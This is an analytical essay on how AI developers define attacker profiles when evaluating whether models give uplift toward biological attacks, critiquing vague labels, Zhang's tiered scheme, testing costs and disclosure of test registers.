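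The label "undergraduate-level" doesn't specify a field of study. Anthropic gives a STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background. That would cover both a software engineer who last studied biology at school, and so falls in Zhang's first or second knowledge tier, and a microbiologist who could be in the third. If a trial recruited mostly engineers and found no uplift, a developer could truthfully report that STEM graduates had gained nothing, even if microbiologists would have gained a lot.

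"Expert" raises the same problem at a higher skill level. Aum's virologist, for example, worked on bacteria. Zhang's knowledge tiers draw partly on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who reserves "expert" for people with practical experience of developing weapons and calls those with only advanced scientific training "sub-experts". By that standard, most PhD-level "experts" in developers' trials are sub-experts, as were nearly all the scientists who worked for terrorist groups in the historical record. A doctorate also doesn't indicate whether someone has insider access, such as Ivins had to anthrax.

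The label "well-resourced group" draws attention to what more people and money can achieve and away from the trouble they bring. Zhang's organisational tiers do this too, since they rise with size, and Zhang cites research linking larger, better-connected terrorist groups to more deaths. But every extra member is another person who might reveal the plan. Suppose each member independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of giving it away. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent, for a group of four, 26 per cent for a group of 30 and 63 per cent for a group of 100.

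A group can reduce this danger by telling each member only what they need to know, but then its specialists can't easily solve problems together. AI companies face the same trade-off when they protect their secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up sensitive knowledge but warn that strict protection slows research and limits collaboration. A covert weapons team would probably suffer more, because it can't advertise for replacements or ask outsiders for help.

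### Objections to the scheme

Zhang set out to classify only capacities, so the attributes do not include intent. A large pharmaceutical company would score near the top on most of them without being a threat to anyone. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), which concerns hacking, argues that an AI capability does more damage when it appeals to people who are both highly capable and determined to cause great harm. Analysts can estimate intent separately, as Righetti does with his rate of trying.

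This reply works well for how many people would attack, but less well for what they would attempt. The Rajneeshees, who only wanted to keep voters at home, needed far less skill than a group hoping to start an epidemic. A profile therefore also has to name the attacker's goal. CSIS asks evaluators to specify the harmful outcome first, then the actor and the resources that actor already has.

The table also has no row for lawful access. Zhang mentions insiders under the second infrastructure tier, but that tier also covers anyone who can use a university laboratory or a restricted computer system. Zhang's imaginary microbiologist and Ivins are both in this tier, although only Ivins is known to have had lawful access to anthrax. The gap is serious because insiders appear often in the record of biological crimes, but it is easy to fix. Zhang designed the table so that others could add rows,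 and a seventh could record whether the attacker's job already involves handling the material.

The number of possible profiles is a more practical difficulty. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four give 5⁵ × 4, or 12,500, combinations. At the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost, testing them all would take about $24 billion. Many combinations don't need testing because they are implausible, such as a lone attacker with a budget under $1,000 and a large permanent factory. A developer could test one main profile and then run six more trials, each changing a single attribute, for about $13 million in total. These trials would miss combined effects. For example, extra money may help only an attacker who also has time to spend it.

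CSIS suggests a coarser set of tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. These tests cost less, but they describe attackers by label again. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by choosing one example of each type and filling in all six rows for it.

Critics could also object that 29 tiers imply more knowledge than anyone has. Zhang calls the highest money tier preliminary because so few expensive plots are on record. RAND found that specialists agreed much less about what its two strongest levels of attacker could do than about the three weaker ones. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the attackers who could do the most damage. Zhang's scheme accepts ranges for this reason, so a developer can write "tiers 2 to 4" when it doesn't know the exact tier. However, an evaluator under pressure may prefer a single number because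 it looks more professional.

A study may also fill in an attacker profile and then not use it. Shanghai AI Lab described the staff and facilities of its four attackers, then tested models with automated questions and no human participants. Those tests can be a sensible first check, but the same scores would have to represent both a novice at home and hundreds of researchers. Zhang's auditors would have to look for this mismatch, because a completed table could hide it.

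Attackers could also read a public register and see which profiles developers had tested and which they had not. The danger seems small, because an attacker who learns that a profile is untested still would not know whether the model could help. Detailed results are more sensitive, since they could show someone with a particular background which tasks a model does well. A developer could publish the profile and its date but give the detailed results only to the auditors.
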